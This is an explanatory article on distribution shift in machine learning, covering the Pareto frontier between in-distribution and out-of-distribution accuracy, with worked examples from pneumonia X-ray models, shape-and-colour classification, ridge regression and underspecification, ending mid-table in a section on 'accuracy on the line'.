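# The Pareto frontier of predictive models under distribution shift: trading in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy

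## Distribution shift and the Pareto frontier

A predictive model maps an input, such as a chest X-ray, to a prediction, such as the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Distribution shift is the difference between the distribution of a model's training data and the distribution of the data it receives in use. The most accurate model on data like its training data is not always the most accurate on the new data. When no model is best on both, a developer has to trade one kind of accuracy against the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of performance values that no available model can improve on one distribution without losing accuracy on another.

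Moving a diagnostic model between hospitals is a common example of distribution shift. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on new X-rays from both hospitals and from a patient network at Indiana University. They measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The network trained on Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.802 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on X-rays from the NIH.

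Such a drop is common but not certain. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in three of their five comparisons, and neither single-hospital network did significantly worse on data from Indiana than on data from its own hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that all six models it covered did worse on outside data, mostly only slightly, but six models are too few to establish how often a drop occurs.

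### Risk, environments and ordinary training

Write $P$ for a distribution over pairs $(X,Y)$ of an input and its label, $f$ for a model, and $\ell$ for a loss function, which assigns a number to how bad a prediction is. The risk of $f$ on $P$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(Y, f(X))].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) models the label as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the input, which allows for labelling errors and for factors that affect the label but are missing from the input. Two X-rays that look the same can then have different labels, so even the best possible model may have a risk above zero.

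Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because $P$ is unknown. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average loss on a sample of $n$ training examples,

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f(x_i)),$$

a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which a low average on the sample implies a low risk on $P$. A second distribution $Q$ appears nowhere in the formula, so the same argument promises nothing about the risk on $Q$.

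Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Both terms are relative to a model, so a new X-ray from Mount Sinai is ID for the network trained there and OOD for the one trained at the NIH. An environment, or domain, is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ for all the environments in which a model should work and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$ for the smaller, finite set that supplies its training data.

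### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the usual names for shifts say which factor changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on distribution shift in language tasks, lists four, with $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the new one:

- Covariate shift changes the inputs, from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$, and leaves $p(y\mid x)$ alone. A hospital with older patients sees different X-rays, but a given X-ray means the same thing there.
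- Label shift changes the class frequencies, from $p(y)$ to $q(y)$, and leaves $p(x\mid y)$ alone. Pneumonia becomes more common while its appearance on an X-ray stays as it was.
- Concept shift changes the relation of label to input, from $p(y\mid x)$ to $q(y\mid x)$, while the inputs keep their distribution. Two hospitals that draw the line for "pneumonia" in different places would label the same set of X-rays differently.
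- Subpopulation shift changes the mix of groups. The training data are a mixture $\sum_k \alpha_k\, p_k(x,y)$ and the new data are $\sum_k \beta_k\, p_k(x,y)$, with the same groups in other proportions. About 93% of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays with a recorded department came from inpatient wards and the rest from the emergency department, so a tool for emergency use alone would face this shift.

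Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse, because a change in class frequencies also changes what a given input implies. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as likely on an X-ray with pneumonia as on one without, at every hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, so by Bayes' rule the shadow raises the probability of pneumonia there to about 84%. At the NIH, where pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of X-rays, the same shadow raises it to about 11%. Someone who knows the new class frequencies can correct a model's probabilities for this. There is no such correction for concept shift, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest kind for any learning method, since no model can stay accurate under arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

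Real shifts rarely involve only one kind of change. Mount Sinai and NIH patients differed in age as well as in pneumonia rates, with average ages of 63 and 47 respectively. The labels were also produced differently. Curators in Indiana assigned them by hand from radiologists' reports, the NIH used proprietary text-analysis software, and Zech and colleagues trained their own software on 405 hand-labelled reports from Mount Sinai. "Pneumonia" may therefore not mean quite the same thing in the three datasets. The review article *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists scanners, referral patterns and record systems as other differences between hospitals, and treats lower performance at other hospitals as expected.

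### Dominance and the frontier

With $K$ distributions of interest, one number no longer describes a model's performance. Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions*, use a vector with one entry for each distribution. When every entry is a risk, it reads

$$\mathbf{R}(f) = (R_1(f), \ldots, R_K(f)).$$

Single numbers always have an order, but vectors may not: one model can be better on the first entry and worse on the second. What remains is a partial order. A model $f$ dominates a model $g$ if

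$$R_k(f) \le R_k(g) \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad R_k(f) < R_k(g) \text{ for at least one } k.$$

A model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ is Pareto-optimal if no model in $\mathcal{F}$ dominates it. The Pareto frontier is the set of risk vectors of the Pareto-optimal models:

$$\{\mathbf{R}(f) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ \text{no } g \in \mathcal{F} \text{ dominates } f\}.$$

The Pareto set consists of the models themselves. Five invented models, each with an error rate on one ID test and one OOD test, illustrate the definition.

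| Model | ID error | OOD error | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | none |
| B | 7% | 22% | none |
| C | 8% | 24% | B |
| D | 12% | 15% | none |
| E | 12% | 19% | D |

B beats C on both tests. D ties with E on the ID test and beats it on the OOD test, which is enough to dominate it. A developer who cares only about these two numbers has no reason to choose C or E. The choice among A, B and D depends on how much each kind of error matters. Going from A to B raises ID error by two points and lowers OOD error by eight. Going from B to D raises ID error by five points and lowers OOD error by seven.

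Terminology for ties also varies across the field. In *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) say that one model "strictly dominates" another only if it is better on every objective, and they call a model weakly Pareto-optimal if no other model strictly dominates it. E is weakly Pareto-optimal in that sense, though there is no reason to choose it over D.

If one model has the lowest risk on every distribution, it dominates every model with a different risk vector, so the frontier is a single point and there is no trade-off. The 2021 thesis mentions a case at the opposite extreme, a two-class task in which the new distribution swaps the probabilities of the two labels for every input. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, each model's error on the new distribution is exactly one minus its error on the old one. Any gain in accuracy on one distribution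 is then an equal loss on the other, so no model dominates any other and all of them lie on the frontier, including the useless ones. Being on the frontier therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is good. Most practical cases fall between these extremes, for reasons related to which input features a model relies on.

### A frontier belongs to a class of models and a set of distributions

If the table included a sixth model with 6% ID error and 14% OOD error, that model would dominate B, C, D and E, and the frontier would shrink to A and the new model. The frontier depends on which models are compared, and papers compare very different sets. Wegel and colleagues let the model's parameters take any value. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) compares a finite list of settings for a model that is already trained.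 Experimental papers often compare only the models that somebody trained, and a better one may exist that nobody tried.

The frontier depends just as much on which distributions are compared. If the comparison includes a third hospital, where C has 10% error and B has 20%, then B no longer dominates C. Except when models tie exactly, including another distribution can add models to the frontier but cannot remove any.

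The pneumonia study shows both effects with real numbers. Zech and colleagues also trained a network on pooled X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, so there are three networks to compare, with three test hospitals. The entries are AUCs, so higher is better. Dominance requires only a score for each distribution, so the definition still applies with the inequalities reversed.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
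|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals dominates the one trained only at Mount Sinai. It does not dominate the NIH network, which is slightly better at the NIH, but it would if the NIH results were left out. On a pooled test set of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, the joint network scores 0.931, far above its result at either hospital alone. Much of that score is possible without detecting pneumonia in the X-rays, since ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gives 0.861 on the same set. Treating the two hospitals as one distribution therefore gives a different frontier from treating them as two, even with the same networks.

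*Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (Dong, Zhao and Lu, 2026) uses "frontier" more loosely, to mean a collection of candidate models that differ in how well they fit the target data, how much they rely on source data, how much labeling and computation they need, and how accessible their internals are. The method combines these candidates into one predictor and does not compute a set of undominated risk vectors.

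### The true frontier and the estimated one

The definitions above use true risks, but a developer only has estimates from finite samples. Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, therefore distinguish truly Pareto-optimal models, which no alternative dominates in true risk, from empirically Pareto-optimal ones, which no alternative dominates on the data at hand. The two sets can differ. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, tuned random forests on a credit dataset and found that some models on the frontier of one sample were dominated on the next. In the table of pneumonia networks, the NIH network is on the frontier because it scores 0.750 against 0.733, but the 95% confidence intervals of those two scores overlap for most of their length, so it may not be on the true frontier.

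### What data the developer has

Methods for handling distribution shift differ in which entries of the risk vector they let a developer estimate. The target distribution is the one the model will be used on. Three situations are common.

*Labelled data from the target distribution.* A hospital that adopts an outside model may have a few hundred of its own X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. It can then estimate the target risk of any candidate directly, and the difficulty is that the sample is usually small. Dong and colleagues assume this situation. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, files it under transfer learning and reserves "domain adaptation" for the case where the hospital has X-rays but no diagnoses. Unlabelled inputs are worth less, though under pure covariate shift they go a long way. If $p(x)$ is positive wherever $q(x)$ is, then

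$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\,\ell(Y, f(X))\right],$$

so a developer who can estimate the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ from the two sets of inputs can estimate the target risk from training labels alone. Under concept shift the formula is wrong, and the unlabelled inputs give no warning of it.

In the usual setting of domain generalisation, a developer has data from several training environments but none from the target. The joint network is an example, with the NIH and Mount Sinai as training environments and Indiana as the unseen target. The developer can estimate the risk in each training environment and draw a frontier among those risks, but cannot estimate the risk in the target. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out that any method must therefore assume that something stays the same between the training environments and the target. Variation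 among the training environments is the only evidence about what that might be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that if a misleading shortcut has the same correlation with the label in every training environment, the data contain no sign that it is unstable.

A developer may have only one training distribution and no sample from the target. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) calls this setting single-source domain generalisation, while others, including *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), count it as ordinary domain generalisation. The developer can estimate only the ID entry of the risk vector from data. Any estimate of the OOD entry depends on an assumption about which shifts are plausible, and a developer who assumes different shifts may prefer a different model.

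## Why one model may not be best on both distributions

Even when two distributions differ a great deal, one available model may have the lowest risk on both. A trade-off needs a further cause, such as a change in the relation between inputs and labels, available models that are too simple to fit both distributions, or too little training data to determine the best model.

### When the frontier is a single point

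Take pure covariate shift, with squared error as the loss. The best prediction for an input $x$ is its average label, $f_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. Because covariate shift leaves $p(y \mid x)$ alone, $f_0$ is the same function under $P$ and $Q$. The risk of any model $f$ splits into two parts,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(f(X) - f_0(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big],$$

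and the same split holds with $Q$ in place of $P$. The second part is noise that no model can remove. The first part is zero for $f_0$, however the inputs are distributed. If the model class contains $f_0$, nothing in the class beats it on either distribution. The same reasoning works for error rates, where the best model picks the more probable label for each input.

A model can be the best on both distributions and still be less accurate on the new one, so a drop in accuracy is not evidence of a trade-off. For example, if diagnoses are less certain in older patients and the new hospital has more of them, $f_0$ has a higher risk there, but no other model would do better.

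Under these conditions ordinary training can find $f_0$ without any target data. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) notes that when the class contains $f_0$, minimising the average loss on training data also minimises the target risk in the limit of a large sample. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) gives a rate for maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training labels most probable. For a large set of such problems, its extra loss on the target falls roughly as

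$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\, \mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and the Fisher information matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much source and target data reveal about each parameter. The trace is large when target predictions depend on parameters about which the source data carry little information. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no other method achieves a better rate.

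If the training data contain no inputs of some kind, they may not determine $f_0$, because two models can agree on every training input and disagree on inputs of that kind. The frontier is still a single point, but training may not find it.

### Concept shift: shape and colour

When the relation between input and label changes, the best prediction for a given input can change too. A simplified version of ColoredMNIST, a benchmark of coloured handwritten digits, shows how this produces a frontier. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes the benchmark's three environments as +90%, +80% and −90%, according to how colour relates to the label. Models that rely on colour do well in the first two and fail badly in the third.

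Suppose images have two equally common labels, and an image's shape and colour each point to one of them. Shape points to the right label 75% of the time, both ID and OOD. Colour points to the right label 90% of the time ID and 10% of the time OOD. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so multiplying their probabilities gives the frequency of each combination.

| Shape points to | Colour points to | ID | OOD |
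|---|---|---|---|
| right label | right label | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| right label | wrong label | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| wrong label | right label | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| wrong label | wrong label | 2.5% | 22.5% |

A model can distinguish only between inputs where shape and colour indicate the same label and inputs where they indicate different labels. When they agree, it can predict that label or the other one. When they disagree, it can predict the label indicated by shape or the one indicated by colour. These choices give four possible rules, and adding the relevant rows gives the accuracy of each.

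| Rule | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% |
| Follow colour | 90% | 10% |
| Predict against colour | 10% | 90% |
| Predict against shape | 25% | 25% |

Following shape dominates predicting against it, and no other rule is dominated. Combining colour and shape does not improve ID accuracy. When they conflict on ID data, colour is right three times as often as shape (22.5% of all ID examples against 7.5%), so the best ID rule ignores shape.

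A model can also randomise. If it follows colour on a random fraction $t$ of images and shape on the rest, its ID accuracy is $75 + 15t$ percent and its OOD accuracy is $75 - 65t$ percent. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, these values trace the segment from 75/75 to 90/10. Randomising between shape and the opposite of colour gives the segment from 75/75 to 10/90. The four rules are the corners of a parallelogram that contains the accuracies of all possible rules, and these two segments are its upper-right edges, which form the whole frontier. Randomising between colour and its opposite gives points such as 50/50, which shape dominates.

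To choose a point, put weight $w$ on ID accuracy and $1 - w$ on OOD accuracy. The weighted accuracies, in percent, are

$$\text{shape: } 75, \qquad \text{colour: } 90w + 10(1-w) = 10 + 80w, \qquad \text{against colour: } 10w + 90(1-w) = 90 - 80w.$$

The colour rule beats the shape rule when $10 + 80w > 75$, which means $w > 0.8125$. The opposite-of-colour rule beats the shape rule when $90 - 80w > 75$, which means $w < 0.1875$. The shape rule is best between these two thresholds. At each threshold, the rules that are best on either side tie with each other and with every mixture of the two. No weight makes a mixture strictly better than both rules.

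Switching from shape to colour raises ID accuracy by 15 points and lowers OOD accuracy by 65, so it is better only if an ID point is worth more than about 4.3 OOD points. The weight can also be a forecast of the share of future images that will resemble the ID data. If that share is $w$ and the rest resemble the OOD data, colour will predict the right label $10 + 80w$ percent of the time, and it is better than shape when that exceeds 75%.

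Concept shift alone is not enough for a trade-off. If colour were right 80% of the time OOD, following it would score 90/80 and dominate shape, even though its relation to the label had changed. The trade-off appears once colour's OOD reliability drops below shape's 75%. Predicting against colour becomes the best OOD rule only if colour is right less than 25% of the time. The reliability of shape matters too. If shape were right 95% of the time everywhere, it would be the best guide on both distributions, and even a complete reversal of colour would leave the frontier for accuracy a single point. (A loss that also scores predicted probabilities could still show a trade-off, because colour would affect how confident the best model should be.)

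Shape is an invariant feature here, because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) writes this condition for a set of features $V$ and any two environments $e$ and $e'$ as

$$\mathbb{P}_e(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{P}_{e'}(Y \mid V).$$

Colour is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training data but relates to it differently elsewhere. Bell and Wang (2026) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that statisticians use "spurious" for any correlation that isn't causal. The correlation between tides and moonlight is spurious by that definition, since the phase of the moon drives both, but it is stable enough to be useful for prediction. They also discuss the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues, which detected a metal token that technicians place on the patient before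 taking an X-ray. The token's position differs slightly between hospitals, so it helps indicate how common pneumonia is at the patient's hospital but shows nothing about the lungs.

Even a cause of the label may not have an invariant relation to it if the developer cannot observe the other causes. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* considers data in which only some causes are recorded. If the distribution of an unrecorded cause changes, the relation between the recorded causes and the label can change too, although the underlying mechanism is the same. The developer then faces concept shift, though the same change would be covariate shift if all the causes were recorded.

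### A theorem about adding a spurious feature

The relation between a feature and the label doesn't have to reverse to create a trade-off. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, give a theorem in which a spurious feature only becomes noisier. They use linear regression to establish that even very simple models can face a trade-off, and their experiments look for the same pattern in real data. In each environment $e$, the data follow

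$$y^e = \gamma^\top x_{\text{inv}}^e + \epsilon_{\text{inv}}, \qquad x_{\text{spu}}^e = y^e \mathbf{1} + \alpha^e \circ \epsilon_{\text{spu}}.$$

The label $y$ depends on the invariant features $x_{\text{inv}}$ through fixed coefficients $\gamma$. Each spurious feature is a copy of the label plus noise, and the vector $\alpha^e$ sets how much noise each copy has in that environment (the symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry). A regression uses some chosen set of $d$ features, written $\Phi_d$. Theorem 1 concerns what happens when one more spurious feature joins the set. If $\alpha$ changes enough between ID and OOD data, then

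$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}(\Phi_{d+1}) < \mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}(\Phi_d) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}(\Phi_{d+1}) > \mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}(\Phi_d),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the risk under squared error.

The theorem as printed has an error in the formula for OOD risk, which uses regression coefficients $\beta^{\text{OOD}}$ fitted on OOD data. With those coefficients an extra feature could never raise the risk, since the regression could simply give it a coefficient of zero. The proof in the appendix uses the coefficients that a developer would actually have, those from ID data:

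$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}^{\text{OOD}}\big[(y - \Phi(x)^\top \beta^{\text{ID}})^2\big].$$

The printed theorem also subtracts the risks in the wrong order on the right-hand side of both lines. The conference supplement to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* contains both slips too.

An example with one feature of each kind shows that the corrected claim can hold. Let $y = x_1 + \epsilon$ and $x_2 = y + \alpha\eta$, where $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noise with variance 1. A regression on $x_1$ alone predicts $x_1$ and has a risk of 1 on both distributions. Suppose $\alpha^2 = 1$ on ID data. Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally noisy readings of $y$, so the best regression on both features averages them. Its error is $(\epsilon - \alpha\eta)/2$, so its risk is $(1 + \alpha^2)/4$. On ID data the risk is 0.5, half that of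 the regression on $x_1$ alone. If $\alpha^2 = 9$ on OOD data, the same regression has a risk of 2.5 there.

| Model | ID risk | OOD risk |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ (best fit on ID data) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ (best fit on OOD data) | 0.82 | 0.9 |

The appendix splits OOD risk into the lowest risk possible with the chosen features and the extra risk from using ID coefficients. In this example, adding $x_2$ lowers the first part from 1 to 0.9 but raises the second from 0 to 1.6. Adding $x_2$ increases total OOD risk only if $\alpha$ changes enough, which here means that $\alpha^2$ must exceed 3. If $\alpha^2$ rose only to 2, the averaged model would have an OOD risk of 0.75, and adding $x_2$ would help on both distributions.

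Beyond what the theorem states, the last row of the table shows that giving $x_2$ a small weight is better on both distributions than dropping it. The model that uses only the invariant feature is therefore not on this frontier, which runs from the OOD fit to the ID fit as the weight on $x_2$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. In the shape and colour example, by contrast, the model that uses only the invariant feature is on the frontier. A spurious feature that becomes noisier still carries some information, so a developer who knew how much noise to expect would keep it at a reduced weight.

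*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly describes harmful shifts as those that reverse a non-causal correlation or sufficiently weaken its signal relative to the noise. Real shifts may do neither. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many widely used benchmarks lack such harmful shifts, which would explain why ordinary training often has the best OOD accuracy on them. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* likewise finds that methods restricted to invariant features often do worse than ERM when the other correlations stay stable.

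When researchers reverse a shortcut, the trade-off can look much like the one between colour and shape. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that tries to keep only features that relate to the label in the same way in every training environment. The experiments add three kinds of shortcut to each of three text datasets. Across the nine combinations, IRM's ID accuracy is 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM's, and its OOD accuracy is 6.9 to 58.1 points higher when the shortcut reverses. Because the researchers built and reversed these shortcuts themselves, the figures are a poor guide to how much a developer would gain under an ordinary change of data source.

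### A model class that is too small

Covariate shift can also create a trade-off if the model class does not contain $f_0$. A model that is too simple has to make errors somewhere. Errors reduce accuracy least where inputs are rare, and those regions differ between distributions. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes this as an over-constrained model that fits the data well only in some regions of the input space.

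Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, mention the case of modelling a quadratic relation with a straight line. Suppose, for example, that $y = x^2$ without noise, with ID inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and OOD inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. The curve is steeper in the OOD range, so the best line there is steeper too.

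| Line | ID risk | OOD risk |
|---|---|---|
| $x - 1/6$ (best ID) | 0.006 | 1.339 |
| $2x - 2/3$ (best for equal weights) | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| $3x - 13/6$ (best OOD) | 1.339 | 0.006 |

None of these lines dominates another. If the class includes quadratic functions, $x^2$ has zero risk on both ranges, so the frontier is a single point. A developer can remove this kind of trade-off by using a richer class, given enough data to fit it. A richer class does not help in the shape-and-colour example, because the class there already contains every possible rule.

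Importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by $q(x)/p(x)$, moves a model along such a frontier toward the target's best fit. It doesn't change the frontier itself. It also requires the training and target inputs to overlap, and their ranges in this example don't. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that the same problem affects kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that can fit many kinds of curves depending on the chosen similarity function. As the training data grows, the unweighted version converges to the best approximation of $f_0$ for the training inputs, while the weighted version converges to the best one for the target inputs. These approximations are the same if the model class contains $f_0$.

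Larger models come closer to satisfying that condition, and Gogolashvili and colleagues offer this as a reason why neural networks with many parameters are often more robust to covariate shift. But a large network may still not contain $f_0$. A class of smooth functions, for example, cannot match a relation with a sudden jump. When the class does contain $f_0$, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* proves that the unweighted method needs less data than the weighted one.

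### Too few training data

Suppose the class contains $f_0$ and only the inputs shift. With a finite sample, training returns an estimate of $f_0$ that contains errors, and a developer can influence where those errors fall. Ridge regression makes the choice explicit. It picks the coefficients $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_i^\top b)^2 + \lambda \lVert b \rVert^2,$$

where a larger penalty $\lambda$ pulls the coefficients toward zero. This makes them less sensitive to noise in the training labels but biases them toward zero.

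Take two uncorrelated features, each with a mean square of 1 in the training data, and true coefficients $\beta_1 = 3$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. Ridge regression then divides each ordinary least-squares coefficient by $1 + \lambda$. If the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of coefficient $j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda^2 \beta_j^2 + \sigma^2/n}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

Let $\sigma^2 = n = 25$, so that $\sigma^2/n = 1$. On ID data, errors in both coefficients count, and the best penalty is 0.2. On OOD data, the first feature is always zero, so only the error in the second coefficient counts. That coefficient is small relative to the noise, so the best penalty is larger, at 1. The table gives the expected risk above that of $f_0$.

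| Penalty | ID excess risk | OOD excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

For this procedure at this sample size, penalties between 0.2 and 1 give the models on the frontier. The model class contains a model with zero excess risk on both distributions. As $n$ grows, the best penalty for each distribution goes to zero and the trade-off disappears.

With many features, the best ID and OOD penalties can even have opposite signs. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, study samples in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. When the training features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the best ID penalty is positive. Under covariate shift alone, the best OOD penalty can be negative, which enlarges the coefficients instead of shrinking them. This can happen when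 there are more features than examples and the new inputs vary most in directions where the signal is strong.

A developer can therefore adjust in the wrong direction as well as by the wrong amount. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) similarly distinguishes tuning on the original distribution from tuning on the shifted one, though it gives a special case in which the best penalty is the same for every shift.

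### Misspecification and underspecification

Poor OOD accuracy can have two causes, which call for different remedies. Teney and colleagues use *misspecification* to mean that the training objective conflicts with OOD accuracy, so the model with the best ID accuracy is not the one with the best OOD accuracy. Colour is an example, because a developer who wants OOD accuracy above 10% has to accept ID accuracy below 90%. *Underspecification* means that the training objective does not determine OOD accuracy. Many models have about the same ID accuracy but differ in OOD accuracy, and ordinary training does not favour the ones with better OOD accuracy.

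Suppose we change the earlier example so that shape is always right on both distributions, while colour is always right ID but right only 10% of the time OOD. Following shape then scores 100% ID and 100% OOD, while following colour scores 100% ID and 10% OOD. The frontier is a single point, so there is no trade-off, but both rules fit the ID data equally well and training may return either.

The word "misspecified" has other meanings in related work. In statistics, a model is misspecified if its class does not contain $f_0$, as in the straight-line example. Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if it fails to test what it is meant to test. A model class can be misspecified in the statistical sense without any conflict between ID and OOD accuracy, for instance if the same straight line is the best fit on both distributions.

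D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, make a similar distinction but call the conflict a "structural" failure. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor may know things about the patient that the image doesn't show, so the most accurate ID model has to use the ink. In deployment the network would help make the diagnosis, before doctors had drawn any marks.

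They mainly argue that many failures are of the other kind, and their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model of infection, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early data therefore determine that difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but the first pair implies that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and the second under 5%. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure determined the forecast, and some forecasts that fitted the early data equally well had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

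The same problem appears in real genetic data. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that a model can substitute one for another with little effect on ID accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models from data on a mostly British population to predict pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice among such variants. The models performed similarly on British test data but varied far more on people outside that group. The rank correlation between performance on the two test sets was only 0.135, so picking the best model on British data would have helped little in finding one that transferred well.

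Retraining a model with different random seeds can partly test whether its failure is structural or due to underspecification. If the failure is purely structural, models trained by the same procedure should show the same defects on OOD data. If their OOD accuracy varies widely while ID accuracy barely changes, the procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues caution that small changes such as a new seed explore only some of the models that fit equally well, so a lack of variation doesn't rule out underspecification.

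If a procedure is underspecified, a developer can improve OOD accuracy without lowering ID accuracy by adding a constraint or outside knowledge, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious. The same kind of knowledge can help the developer identify which features to distrust under misspecification, but using it lowers ID accuracy. The two problems can also occur together, so that there is a real trade-off and the procedure still returns a model below the frontier.

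## What measurements of ID and OOD accuracy show

Researchers usually look for a trade-off by training many models and plotting each one's ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A model dominates every model below it and to its left. If the points rise along a line, the model with the highest ID accuracy also has the highest OOD accuracy and is the only one on the observed frontier. If the points fall along a line, no model dominates another, so all of them are on the frontier.

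Many papers summarise such a plot with a correlation. A correlation is computed from all the models, while the frontier depends only on those at the upper right edge. Six invented models illustrate the difference.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | no |
| B | 70% | 60% | no |
| C | 80% | 70% | no |
| D | 90% | 80% | yes |
| E | 92% | 79% | yes |
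| F | 94% | 77% | yes |

The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.98. But a developer would consider only D, E and F, and among these three, models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

### Rising lines

Older theory gave little reason to expect a regular pattern in these plots. Its guarantees typically have the form

$$|\text{acc}_P(f) - \text{acc}_Q(f)| \le d(P, Q),$$

where $d$ is some distance between the two distributions. If the distance is 0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy may have any OOD accuracy from 70% to 100%, and two models with the same ID accuracy may differ by 30 points.

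Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much more regular relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, varying the architecture, random seed, optimiser and amount of training data. They then tested each model on data from its training distribution and at least one other. The table gives some of their results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for after both axes are rescaled.

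| Training data | OOD test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in nearly the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
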